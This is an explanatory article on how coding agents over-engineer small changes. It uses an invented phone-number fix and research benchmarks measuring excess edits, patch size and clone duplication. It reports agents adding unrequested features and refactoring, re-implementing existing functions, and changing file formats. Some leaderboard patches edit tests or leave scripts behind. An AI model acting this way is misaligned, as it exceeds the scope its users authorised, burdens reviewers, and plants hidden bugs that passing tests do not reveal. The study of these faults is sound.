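# How coding agents over-engineer small changes: duplicate functions, oversized pull requests and vague prompts

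## What a small change is and how an agent makes it large

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user text to copy, it changes the program directly. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, tells its customers that they describe what they want and the model works out how to build it, whether or not they watch. Over-engineering, a common fault of this way of working, happens when someone asks for a small change and the agent also adds a good deal of code that nobody requested.

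The companies that sell agents know about this fault. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in unwanted flexibility. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a stronger 2026 model, still includes a ready-made instruction against unrequested tidying and refactoring. These are a vendor's remarks about its own products, and they don't include how often the behavior occurs.

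The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI are harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness works. The harness sends the user's request to the model along with its own instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This may repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user, regardless of how much code has changed by then.

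### How a change reaches a project

Programmers keep a program in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change. Most of the program's text is functions, which are named pieces of code that do one job and that other code can call. A patch, or diff, is the set of lines that a change adds and removes. Added lines are marked with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign.

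A pull request is a patch that its author submits to a project for review before it becomes part of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a workflow in which the author works on a separate branch of the code, opens the pull request, revises it as comments arrive and then merges it. Reviewers comment on the diff line by line, and automated checks run the project's tests, which are short programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Projects differ in how many reviewers must approve. At Google, one reviewer's "looks good to me" is enough by default, provided the author has resolved all comments and obtained the necessary approvals.

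### One request, two patches

The following example is invented. An online shop asks new customers for a phone number. One of them types 020 7946 0958 and the shop refuses it, because the signup code accepts digits only and the number contains spaces. Someone tells a coding agent: "Signup rejects phone numbers with spaces. Please fix." The signup code reads:

```python
from accounts import save_user

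def signup(form):
    phone = form["phone"]
    if not phone.isdigit():
        raise ValueError("Invalid phone number")
    save_user(form["name"], phone)
```

The shop's billing code dealt with the same problem long ago. It contains a function that removes spaces and hyphens:

```python
def normalize_phone(raw):
    return raw.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")
```

A developer who knows about `normalize_phone` needs three lines, two added and one removed:

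```diff
 from accounts import save_user
+from billing import normalize_phone

 def signup(form):
-    phone = form["phone"]
+    phone = normalize_phone(form["phone"])
```

The agent in the example goes about it differently:

```diff
 from accounts import save_user

+def clean_phone_number(value):
+    """Remove spaces and hyphens."""
+    return "".join(c for c in value if c not in " -")
+
+class PhoneValidator:
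+    def __init__(self, min_length=7, max_length=15):
+        self.min_length = min_length
+        self.max_length = max_length
+
+    def validate(self, phone):
+        if not phone.isdigit():
+            raise ValueError("Invalid phone number")
+        if not self.min_length <= len(phone) <= self.max_length:
+            raise ValueError("Wrong length")
+
+class SignupForm:
+    def __init__(self, data):
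+        self.name = data["name"]
+        self.phone = clean_phone_number(data["phone"])
+
+    def save(self):
+        PhoneValidator().validate(self.phone)
+        save_user(self.name, self.phone)
+
 def signup(form):
-    phone = form["phone"]
-    if not phone.isdigit():
-        raise ValueError("Invalid phone number")
-    save_user(form["name"], phone)
+    SignupForm(form).save()
```

It also adds a file of tests:

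```diff
+import pytest
+from signup import PhoneValidator, clean_phone_number
+
+def test_removes_spaces():
+    assert clean_phone_number("020 7946 0958") == "02079460958"
+
+def test_removes_hyphens():
+    assert clean_phone_number("020-7946-0958") == "02079460958"
+
+def test_rejects_letters():
+    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
+        PhoneValidator().validate("phone")
+
+def test_rejects_short_number():
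+    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
+        PhoneValidator().validate("123")
```

Leaving out blank lines, the count is as follows.

| Part of the agent's patch | Added | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel function `clean_phone_number` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Validator class | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Signup form rebuilt as a class | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Tests | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Whole patch | 32 | 4 | 36 |

Both patches do what the request asked, and the customer can now sign up. The agent's patch is twelve times as long.

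### Four things inside the larger patch

`clean_phone_number` is a re-implementation, meaning new code that does what an existing function in the repository does. It takes up only three of the patch's 36 lines, so anyone judging the patch by its length would hardly notice it.

Over-editing means changing more existing code than the task requires. Here the task required changing one existing line, and the agent removed four, including the check for digits. The check still works the same way in its new place, but a reviewer has to read it again to find that out.

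The patch also contains features and refactoring that nobody requested. The `SignupForm` class is an example of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The length limits in `PhoneValidator` are a new feature, and they stop customers with six-digit local numbers from signing up, which they could do before the patch. Refactoring often involves over-editing, as it does here, but an agent can also reword an old line without restructuring anything, or add a whole class without changing any old lines.

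Added tests, by contrast, may be welcome. Google's *Small CLs* (CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a patch under review) requires new or updated tests with any change to the program's logic, so even the three-line fix is incomplete by that standard. Whether a test belongs in the patch therefore depends largely on the scope of the request, meaning the changes it authorises, stated or implied. In a project with Google's rule, a test for numbers with spaces is within scope even though the request doesn't mention it. Most of the agent's twelve lines would still be hard to defend, since two of the four tests exercise the validator that nobody wanted, and the other two exercise the duplicate function and never call `signup`.

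The request in the example is a vague prompt. It names only the symptom and leaves out the desired behaviour, the limits of the change and the existing code to use. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises users to be explicit with coding agents about reuse, test expectations and acceptance criteria, but the shop's request includes none of these.

### Types of code clone

Researchers had studied duplicated code for decades before agents wrote any. Their word for a fragment that duplicates another is a code clone, and Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the four types on which the field agrees. Type 1 clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments. Type 2 clones may also differ in names and in literal values such as numbers. In Type 3 clones someone has added, removed or altered statements as well. Type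 4 clones look different and do the same or a similar job. Here is each type as a copy of `normalize_phone`:

```python
# Type 1: only a comment differs
def normalize_phone(raw):  # used by signup
    return raw.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")

# Type 2: the names differ
def clean_phone(value):
    return value.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")

# Type 3: a statement differs (dots go too)
def clean_phone(value):
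    return value.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "").replace(".", "")

# Type 4: different code, same result
def clean_phone(value):
    return "".join(c for c in value if c not in " -")
```

The agent's function is a Type 4 clone. The boundaries of Types 3 and 4 are fuzzy, and *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that a clone has no precise definition and depends on the chosen standard of similarity. *A Study on Code Clone Lifecycles in Pull Requests* (Uchoa, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) leaves Type 4 out of its count because identifying it is so subjective. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect Type 4 to be the typical clone that agents produce. They reason that people copy and paste, which yields Types 1 and 2, while a language model generates code afresh from probabilities.

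Detection tools also usually ignore fragments shorter than 6 to 15 lines, according to Svajlenko and Roy, since very short matches tend to be accidental. `normalize_phone` has two lines, so a tool with those settings would miss even an exact copy.

### What a second copy costs

Suppose the shop opens abroad half a year later and decides to store every number with its country code, so that a leading 0 becomes 44. A maintainer converts the numbers on file and updates the function in the billing code:

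```python
def normalize_phone(raw):
    digits = raw.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")
    return "44" + digits[1:] if digits.startswith("0") else digits
```

If the shop had merged the three-line fix, signup would call this function and follow the new rule at once. With the agent's patch, signup still runs `clean_phone_number`, which the maintainer has never heard of. When a new customer types 020 7946 0958, signup stores 02079460958 and reports no error. Billing turns the same typed number into 442079460958, searches for it and finds no customer.

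Programmers have a rule against this, "don't repeat yourself", and there is evidence from human-written code of the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, originally from 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues searched five systems in C#, Java and Cobol and found 1,427 groups of clones. In 724 of them, the copies differed. The systems' developers judged 203 of these differences unintentional and confirmed 107 of those as faults, including 17 serious enough to risk a crash or lost data. In one case, somebody had added a check for a missing value to one copy of a function but not to the other. The figures are, if anything, low, because the researchers counted every doubtful case as harmless and the Cobol developers rated only a sample.

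Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) are less alarmed. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* found documented faults in 17% of the Type 3 clones in three Java systems, but the developers had fixed half of those faults in every copy. After reviewing earlier work, the researchers conclude that Type 3 clones do not seem more fault-prone than other code. Duplication can even be sensible, for example where two parts of a program should be free to develop separately.

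The maintainers' awareness of the copies may reconcile the two findings. Wagner and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the weak link they found. The Cobol maintainers whom Juergens and colleagues interviewed routinely searched for duplicates when making any change, and only 10% of the differences in their system were unintentional, against 28% on average. A person who pastes a function knows at the time that an original exists, but when an agent writes the second copy, quite possibly nobody knows. Neither study covered agents, so applying the findings to them is an inference, though it is hard to see why an unknown copy would do less harm when a machine wrote it.

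### What a large patch costs

The remaining lines make extra work for the reviewer first. Google tells its developers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, that 200 lines spread over 50 files are worse than 200 in one, and that a reviewer may reject a change for its size alone. Google's reason is that the reviewer often lacks the context the author built up while writing the change, and when an agent writes the change, its user may lack that context too.

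By these numbers the agent's 36 lines are small, and no rule about length would stop them. The problem is that they mix refactoring with a change in behaviour. Google asks developers to keep refactoring separate from bug fixes, though it allows small cleanups such as improving a variable name. The contributor guide for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, explains that when a patch only moves code, the reviewer can quickly check that behaviour has stayed the same. The shop's patch moves the digit check to a new class and adds a length limit in the same few lines, so the reviewer cannot treat any of it as just a move.

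### Why passing tests shows none of this

Tests compare results, and `clean_phone_number` returns the same results as `normalize_phone`. The billing tests pass because the agent didn't change billing, and its own tests pass because it wrote them to fit its code. No ordinary test fails because a function duplicates another, or because the agent removed four old lines when removing one would have been enough. After the change to country codes, the tests are misleading, since `test_removes_spaces` still expects 02079460958 and so confirms the outdated rule every time it runs.

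The usual way of grading agents has the same problem. For each of its 500 real Python issues, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified provides a set of tests and the developer patch, which is the change a human developer made for the same task. An agent solves the issue if its patch passes the tests, regardless of the patch's length. Huang and colleagues suspect that human reviewers similarly accept code that looks plausible and works, without searching the repository for an older function that does the job.

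Measuring the excess therefore requires other methods. One is to compare the size of the agent's patch with the developer's, which in the example is 36 lines against three. Another is the reuse rate, the share of existing functions a task should build on that the agent's code calls. The shop's task has one such function, so the developer scores 100% and the agent zero. A third is to look for unneeded code, meaning any block of a patch that can be reverted without a test failing. The result depends on whose tests are run. Removing the length limits doesn't break the shop's existing tests, but it does break `test_rejects_short_number`, which the agent wrote, so a feature nobody requested counts as needed.

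## One-line bugs repaired with rewritten functions

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke working code themselves, so they knew that the smallest repair was to change the broken line back. This avoided measuring an agent's patch against a developer's, which may also have changed more than the task required.

The researchers started from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that each have a written specification, a correct solution and tests. They automatically inserted one bug into 232 of the solutions and two into the other 168. They used 14 kinds of bug, such as `<=` in place of `<`, a list index that is off by one, or a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept a broken function only if it failed the original tests. The functions are short, with ten lines of executable code on average and 34 at most. Half of the minimal repairs change a single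 token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none touches more than two lines.

Each model received the specification, the broken function and a request to fix it, and replied once with a whole function. It could not search files or run commands. The experiment therefore tests the language models used in coding agents, without the loop and harness around them.

### Sixty lines for an off-by-one error

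One of the broken functions needed a one-line fix to a boundary that was off by one. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its new code validates the input, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass all five of the task's tests.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so the task doesn't require a long patch. Five tests can't prove that the extra code is useless, and the masking might help someone whose data has gaps. But the original function failed only at one boundary, and its owner now has to review 60 new lines.

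### Excess edit distance

To compare models across all 400 tasks, the researchers needed a single number for how far a repair goes beyond the minimal one. Let C be the broken function, G the original correct one and M the model's version. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer of the two. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess edit distance is then

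E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A score of zero means that the model changed as much as the minimal repair does, and a positive score means that it changed more. Here is an invented example in which the last line should divide instead of multiplying:

```python
def average_order(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order
    return total * len(orders)
```

The body has 18 tokens, and the minimal repair replaces one of them. Two larger repairs also return the right average:

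```python
# Repair with a guard
def average_order(orders):
    if not orders:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order
    return total / len(orders)

# Repair by rewriting
def average_order(orders):
    return sum(orders) / len(orders)
```

| Repair | Tokens in body | Tokens changed | d(M, C) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18 | 1 | 1/18 = 0.056 | 0 |
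| With a guard | 24 | 7 | 7/24 = 0.292 | 0.236 |
| By rewriting | 10 | 13 | 13/18 = 0.722 | 0.667 |

The rewritten function is the shortest of the three, and many programmers would prefer it, but it has by far the highest excess edit distance. Excess edit distance measures how far a patch departs from the existing code, and a patch can change a lot of code while making it shorter. Partly for this reason, the researchers also report added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. The guard raises this score by one point, while the rewrite lowers it by one.

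Programmers' judgments mostly agree with the distance. Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. In 94.8% of the pairs on which they reached a verdict, the patch they found easier to review also had the lower excess. Cognitive complexity matched their verdict in only 72.7%. In a separate check, one annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess and found needless edits in 79. Another 17 were legitimate alternative fixes, so their high scores were false alarms, and 4 were unclear.

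### Differences between models

The table gives results for eight of the models, all with reasoning switched on, so that each writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. Pass rate is the share of the 400 functions that the model repaired at the first attempt, and the excess is averaged over those successful repairs. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the models were also asked to keep as much of the original code as possible.

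| Model | Pass rate | Excess | Pass rate, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 89.0% | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
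| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

The excess under the ordinary request averaged 0.195 across all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. For a function of typical length in this benchmark, about 110 tokens, that is equivalent to inserting about 30 unnecessary tokens. GPT-5's excess of 0.438 is equivalent to inserting about 90.

The models in the table that edited the most also failed most often, so large rewrites don't seem to have made them more reliable. Newer models don't always edit less. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 edited slightly more than Opus 4.6, which had the lowest excess at 0.060.

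Reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 scored 0.299 with and without it, though its repairs were more complex with it. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.327 without reasoning to 0.395 with it. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family of open models, larger versions repaired more functions, but the excess in their successful repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Even so, complete rewrites were a minority. In a larger run, five models each tried to repair 2,000 broken functions, and 8,195 of the 10,000 repairs passed. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the minimal one, and 530, or 6% of the passing repairs, had an excess of 0.5 or more.

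### What the models added, and which bugs set them off

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort those 530 repairs by what each one did besides fixing the bug. A repair can belong to several categories.

| Kind of over-editing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Asked to correct one check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 added parsing and handling for strings, lists and single values |
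| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote processor measurements as one JSON array, where the original wrote one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 had two wrong numbers to correct and also gave the plot new lines, labels, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in word list in case the usual one was missing |

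Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these. The repair that writes a single array passes its tests but will break any other program that reads the file line by line.

GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, the share of defensive generalization falls to 53.0%, so the higher overall share is partly due to GPT-5.5. The labels look fairly reliable, since five models from different companies labelled a sample of 500 repairs and largely agreed, though they agreed only moderately on contract drift.

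Bugs in slices, which select part of a list, led to the largest excess, 0.353 on average, even though models repaired 87.4% of them. List indexing (0.244), sort order (0.239) and comparisons (0.210) came next. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such bugs are ambiguous because an off-by-one index can look like a sign that the author forgot to check the list's length, and the model then treats the rest of the function as suspect. This is plausible, but the figure for slices may rest on few functions, because only three of the 400 original tasks contain a slice bug.

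### A second benchmark, scored by lines

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) measures the same problem by precision, the share of edited lines that a repair needed. In the example above, the repair with a guard edits three lines but needs only one, so its precision is a third. The benchmark's main set contains 5,751 programs, each with one to four faulty lines, and language models wrote the bugs. To find the necessary lines, the researchers put the tested model's edit for one bug into a program where all the other bugs are already fixed, run the tests, and then look for the smallest part of the edit that still passes.

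GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed about 76% of these tasks, but precision was 39.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 71.8% for Sonnet 4.5. On a second set with longer bugs, some of them in files from real repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 77.8% precision and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%. GPT-5.5's edits were less precise than Opus 4.7's on both benchmarks.

The two studies' results agree less on easy bugs. Chai and colleagues first tried swapping operators, much as Zhu and colleagues did, but abandoned this approach because leading models reached at least 90% on both pass rate and precision. Chai and colleagues normally instruct models to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits. If their pilot used the same instruction, that would explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it, since GPT-5.5 still had an excess of 0.159 when asked to preserve the code.

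The line-by-line scores also suggest that models that make large edits fail more often because they break working code. Among the failed repairs that Chai and colleagues inspected, the largest group (39.2%) fixed every injected bug but broke something else.

In a setup closer to how real coding agents work, models could make up to three attempts at 500 of the benchmark's tasks and see the tests and error messages between attempts. More of their repairs passed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code did best among the systems with this feedback, but only about half of the lines it edited were necessary. The models apparently responded to failed tests by rewriting more code instead of using the tests to locate the fault.

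Newer models still edit more than they need to. In *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI documented in July 2026, passed 86.1% of a held-out selection of the benchmark's tasks with a precision of 61.5%. When asked to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, it left 48.0% unchanged and broke 9.3%.

### "Fix and complete my function"

The ordinary request in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may have invited additions. After the specification and the broken function, it read: "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The function had a wrong token in it but was otherwise complete. The word "complete" could lead a model to look for missing validation, so the average excess of 0.195 may partly reflect the wording. A request only to fix the bug might have produced less excess, but the researchers compared theirs only with versions that asked for restraint.

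But the word "complete" can't be the whole explanation. Chai and colleagues also tested a loose version of their prompt, which asks the model to debug code that contains errors but doesn't tell it to complete the code or keep the changes small. With this prompt, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 40 percentage points lower than with the strict version, evidently because it was no longer told to keep the changes small.

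The second condition in Zhu and colleagues' experiment added one clause to the request, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Everything else stayed the same, including the word "complete", so the comparison is sound even if the starting level is inflated. Excess fell in all 50 settings, with the average dropping from 0.195 to 0.131, and added complexity fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 edited about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did without it.

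Stricter wordings did more. The researchers tried several on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model:

| Request | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

A three-line limit suits a benchmark in which no repair needs more than two lines, but it is unclear whether such instructions help agents with ordinary work in a repository.

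### Training a model to edit less

A user has to remember to add the clause, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to get a model to make small edits without it. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten injected bugs. They tested it on the same 14 kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds, such as `min` in place of `max` or `break` in place of `continue`.

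In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, in this case the minimal repairs. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The score, or reward, was

r(M) = 0.1 − E(M) if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

The minimal repair of `average_order` would earn 0.1, and the repair with a guard would earn −0.136. The rewrite with `sum` would earn −0.567, which is less than a program that doesn't work at all would earn. The same is true of any passing repair with an excess above 0.3.

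| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Learning from pairs of small and large repairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

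Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to fix nearly all the familiar bugs, but it failed on most of the new ones. Its training examples undid only 14 kinds of change, and the model seems to have learned to undo those changes but not to find faults in general. Its tiny excess on new bugs means little, because excess was measured only on the minority of repairs that passed. The model also lost nearly half of its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming. Reinforcement learning kept the pass rate steady on new bugs, with about half the excess of the other two methods, and did not harm general programming. It also lowered the model's excess on real Java bugs from 0.114 to 0.060, although the trained model repaired only 7% of them.

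To see which part of the reward mattered, the researchers removed the penalty for excess and rewarded only correctness. The pass rate on new bugs was 73.5%, and the excess was 0.189, nearly four times its level with the full reward. Companies commonly train coding models on whether tests pass, so this result points to a possible cause of over-editing. However, the experiment only compared two rewards, so it doesn't show that such training makes a model edit more than it did before the training.

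Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a reward for correctness alone. Its pass rate on Python repairs rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. In Verilog, a language for designing circuits, that share fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. With a penalty for edit size, the share was 81.6% in Python and 68.1% in Verilog, and the pass rates were slightly higher than without the penalty.

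Zhan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, found that a model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines as it trained on test results alone. In their held-out results, however, the smallest model's edits were slightly shorter after training (13.8 lines against 15.3), though a smaller share of the edited lines was necessary (30.0% against 35.8%). They also warn that penalising edit size reduces correctness. When they applied Ke and colleagues' method, a 4-billion-parameter model passed 1.8 points fewer tasks than it did when trained on tests alone, and a 9-billion one passed 4.6 fewer, but a 27-billion one passed 1.0 more. Zhu and colleagues saw no such reduction, but they acknowledge that their benchmark favours small edits because every bug in it has a small repair.

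### Functions without a repository

That construction also limits how far the main results apply to everyday requests. Real bugs often need changes in several places, and someone who asks for a feature expects new code, so Zhu and colleagues restrict their claims to local repairs. The evidence is strong for those repairs, because neither a vague specification nor a complicated codebase can explain why a model rewrites a ten-line function to correct one operator.

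Because the functions are isolated, they also give an agent no existing code to re-implement. GPT-5.4 had no existing helper to call instead of writing its 60 lines of validation and resampling. In the phone number example, excess edit distance would count the agent's new classes, but it would not account for `normalize_phone`, which is in another file.

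## How much larger agents' patches are than developers' patches

For bugs in real repositories, researchers compare the agent's patch with the developer's because they don't know the smallest repair, as they would if they had planted the bug.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind. It takes 28 entries from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025 and examines the patches that passed the tests. The systems are therefore at least a year old and use models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Five entries use the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models. A few, such as Agentless, are not strictly coding agents, because they follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model decide what to do next.

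For each solved task, the researchers divided the size of the system's patch by the size of the developer's, counting lines added plus lines removed. They averaged these ratios and subtracted 100%, so a system whose patches are on average twice as large scores +100%. In the phone number example, 36 lines against three would be +1,100%.

Luo and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, it is one plus the number of branches and loops. The function `average_order` has one loop, so its complexity is 2, and the guard against an empty list raises it to 3. They calculated how much each patch raised the complexity of the files it changed, and compared that with the increase from the developer's patch.

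All 28 systems made more total changes than the developers. The median system made 121.78% more and added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity. It edited only 13.06% more files. The result for complexity is less uniform than the one for length, since six of the 28 systems added less complexity than the developers did. Here are eight of the entries:

| System | Model | Tasks solved | Total changes | Added complexity | Solved tasks with edits to tests or scripts |
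|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 254 | +18% | −23% | 0 |
| Trae | Several | 376 | +98% | +18% | 0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 359 | +127% | +57% | 6 |
| Moatless | Claude 4 Sonnet | 354 | +133% | +71% | 4 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 333 | +691% | +117% | 43 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 168 | +1,009% | +136% | 136 |
| EntroPO | Qwen Coder 30B | 302 | +4,503% | +638% | 239 |
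| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 341 | +15,143% | +2,829% | 320 |

### Where +15,143% comes from

Z.ai's patches were about 150 times as long as the developers', but most of that length is probably not repair code. In 320 of its 341 solved tasks, the patch also changed tests or contained scripts for reproducing the bug. An agent writes such a script to see the program fail, then runs it again after the repair. If the agent doesn't delete the script, it becomes part of the patch. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Four of ten systems solved the issue, all by changing the same file, but OpenHands also left behind `reproduce_error.py` and `test_edge_cases.py`.

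The way patches are measured exaggerates the difference in size. SWE-bench separates each developer's change into code and tests, and only the code counts as the developer patch, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains. An agent's tests count towards its total, even good ones that a project would have required. Without its tests, the agent's patch in the phone number example would score +700% instead of +1,100%.

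Averaging ratios then magnifies the effect. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks and matches the developer's length in nine of them. In the tenth, the developer changed two lines, and the agent makes the same change but leaves behind a 300-line script. The ratio for that task is 151, which raises the average over all ten to 16, or +1,500%.

The median across systems is more informative than the mean because Z.ai's score has such a large effect on the mean. The mean of the 28 scores is +1,043%, but it drops to +521% without Z.ai, while the median only moves from +122% to +118%. However, each system's score is itself an average over its tasks, so the median system's typical patch may be much less than twice as long as the developer's.

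Tests and scripts don't explain all of the extra length. Five systems made no test or script edits in any solved task, and their patches were still between 18% and 98% longer than the developers'. Three of these five added less complexity than the developers did, so longer patches don't always have more branches.

The method of averaging can reverse the result. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared average patch lengths over 424 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including those the systems hadn't solved. Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 22.0 lines and the developers 38.7, whereas Luo and colleagues found the same system's patches 18% longer than the developers'. Part of the reason is that developers wrote long patches for a few hard tasks, averaging 116 lines against 33 for Agentless, and these greatly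 raise the developers' plain average. On easy tasks, patch lengths were nearly equal.

Added files distort plain averages too. OpenHands, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 857 lines and 7.5 new files per easy task, but only 210 lines and 1.8 new files per moderate task.

### The typical patch of a newer agent

In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on five benchmarks and compared its successful patches with the developers'. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's median patch was close to the developers' in lines, files and functions changed. A typical patch from this agent is therefore not oversized, and if such an agent had a high average, a minority of very long patches would have to be the cause.

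Whether an agent's patch is larger than the reference depends on the benchmark. The same agent wrote larger patches than the reference on FeatBench, a set of feature requests without implementation hints, and smaller ones on FeatureBench, where comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines. The result also varies by model. Across all five benchmarks, 17% of Claude Haiku 4.5's successful patches changed about as many files as the reference, compared with 41% of Sonnet 4.6's and 54% of Opus 4.6's. Each model solved a different set of tasks, though, so these figures don't show that a stronger model would write a smaller patch for the same task.

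Two problems with SWE-bench Verified could also make agents' patches look smaller relative to developers' patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the developer patch or details of the issue for some tasks. A model that remembers the developer's patch will probably write one of similar length, so the benchmark may understate how much the model adds to unfamiliar code. Some developer patches also do more than the issue asks. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer's pull request fixed three issues but the agent's instructions describe only one, so an agent that does exactly what the issue asks could look unusually concise.

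### Which systems write longer patches

Luo and colleagues then sorted the systems by design and compared the average excess in total changes:

| Design factor | Average total changes |
|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | With: +406%; without: +96% |
| Leaderboard rank | Top 12: +223%; bottom 12: +118% |
| Code shown to the model | Fixed window: +300%; full repository: +221%; dynamic selection: +106%; structured: +73% |
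| Instruction to keep the patch small | Explicit: +209%; none: +191%; implicit: +50% |

In iterative refinement, the system revises its patch repeatedly, for example after running tests. Each round may leave extra code behind. Chai and colleagues similarly found that models working on isolated programs responded to failed tests by rewriting more. With structured context, the system selects code by structural unit, such as a class or function, which may keep the model focused on the part that needs repair.

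But these comparisons are between different systems, so they show only association, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A system with iterative refinement may also differ in its model, tools and instructions. The averages for leaderboard rank match the individual scores only without the four systems above +1,000%, which leaves 24. With so few systems, Refact (+654%) or SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet (+691%) can raise the average considerably. These two don't explain the whole difference by rank, since the median is also higher for the top half (+126%) than for the bottom half (+67%).

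The differences between individual patches are also smaller than the averages suggest. The effect size that Luo and colleagues report means that if you pick one random patch from a system with iterative refinement and one from a system without it, the first exceeds its developer patch by the larger amount only about 60% of the time.

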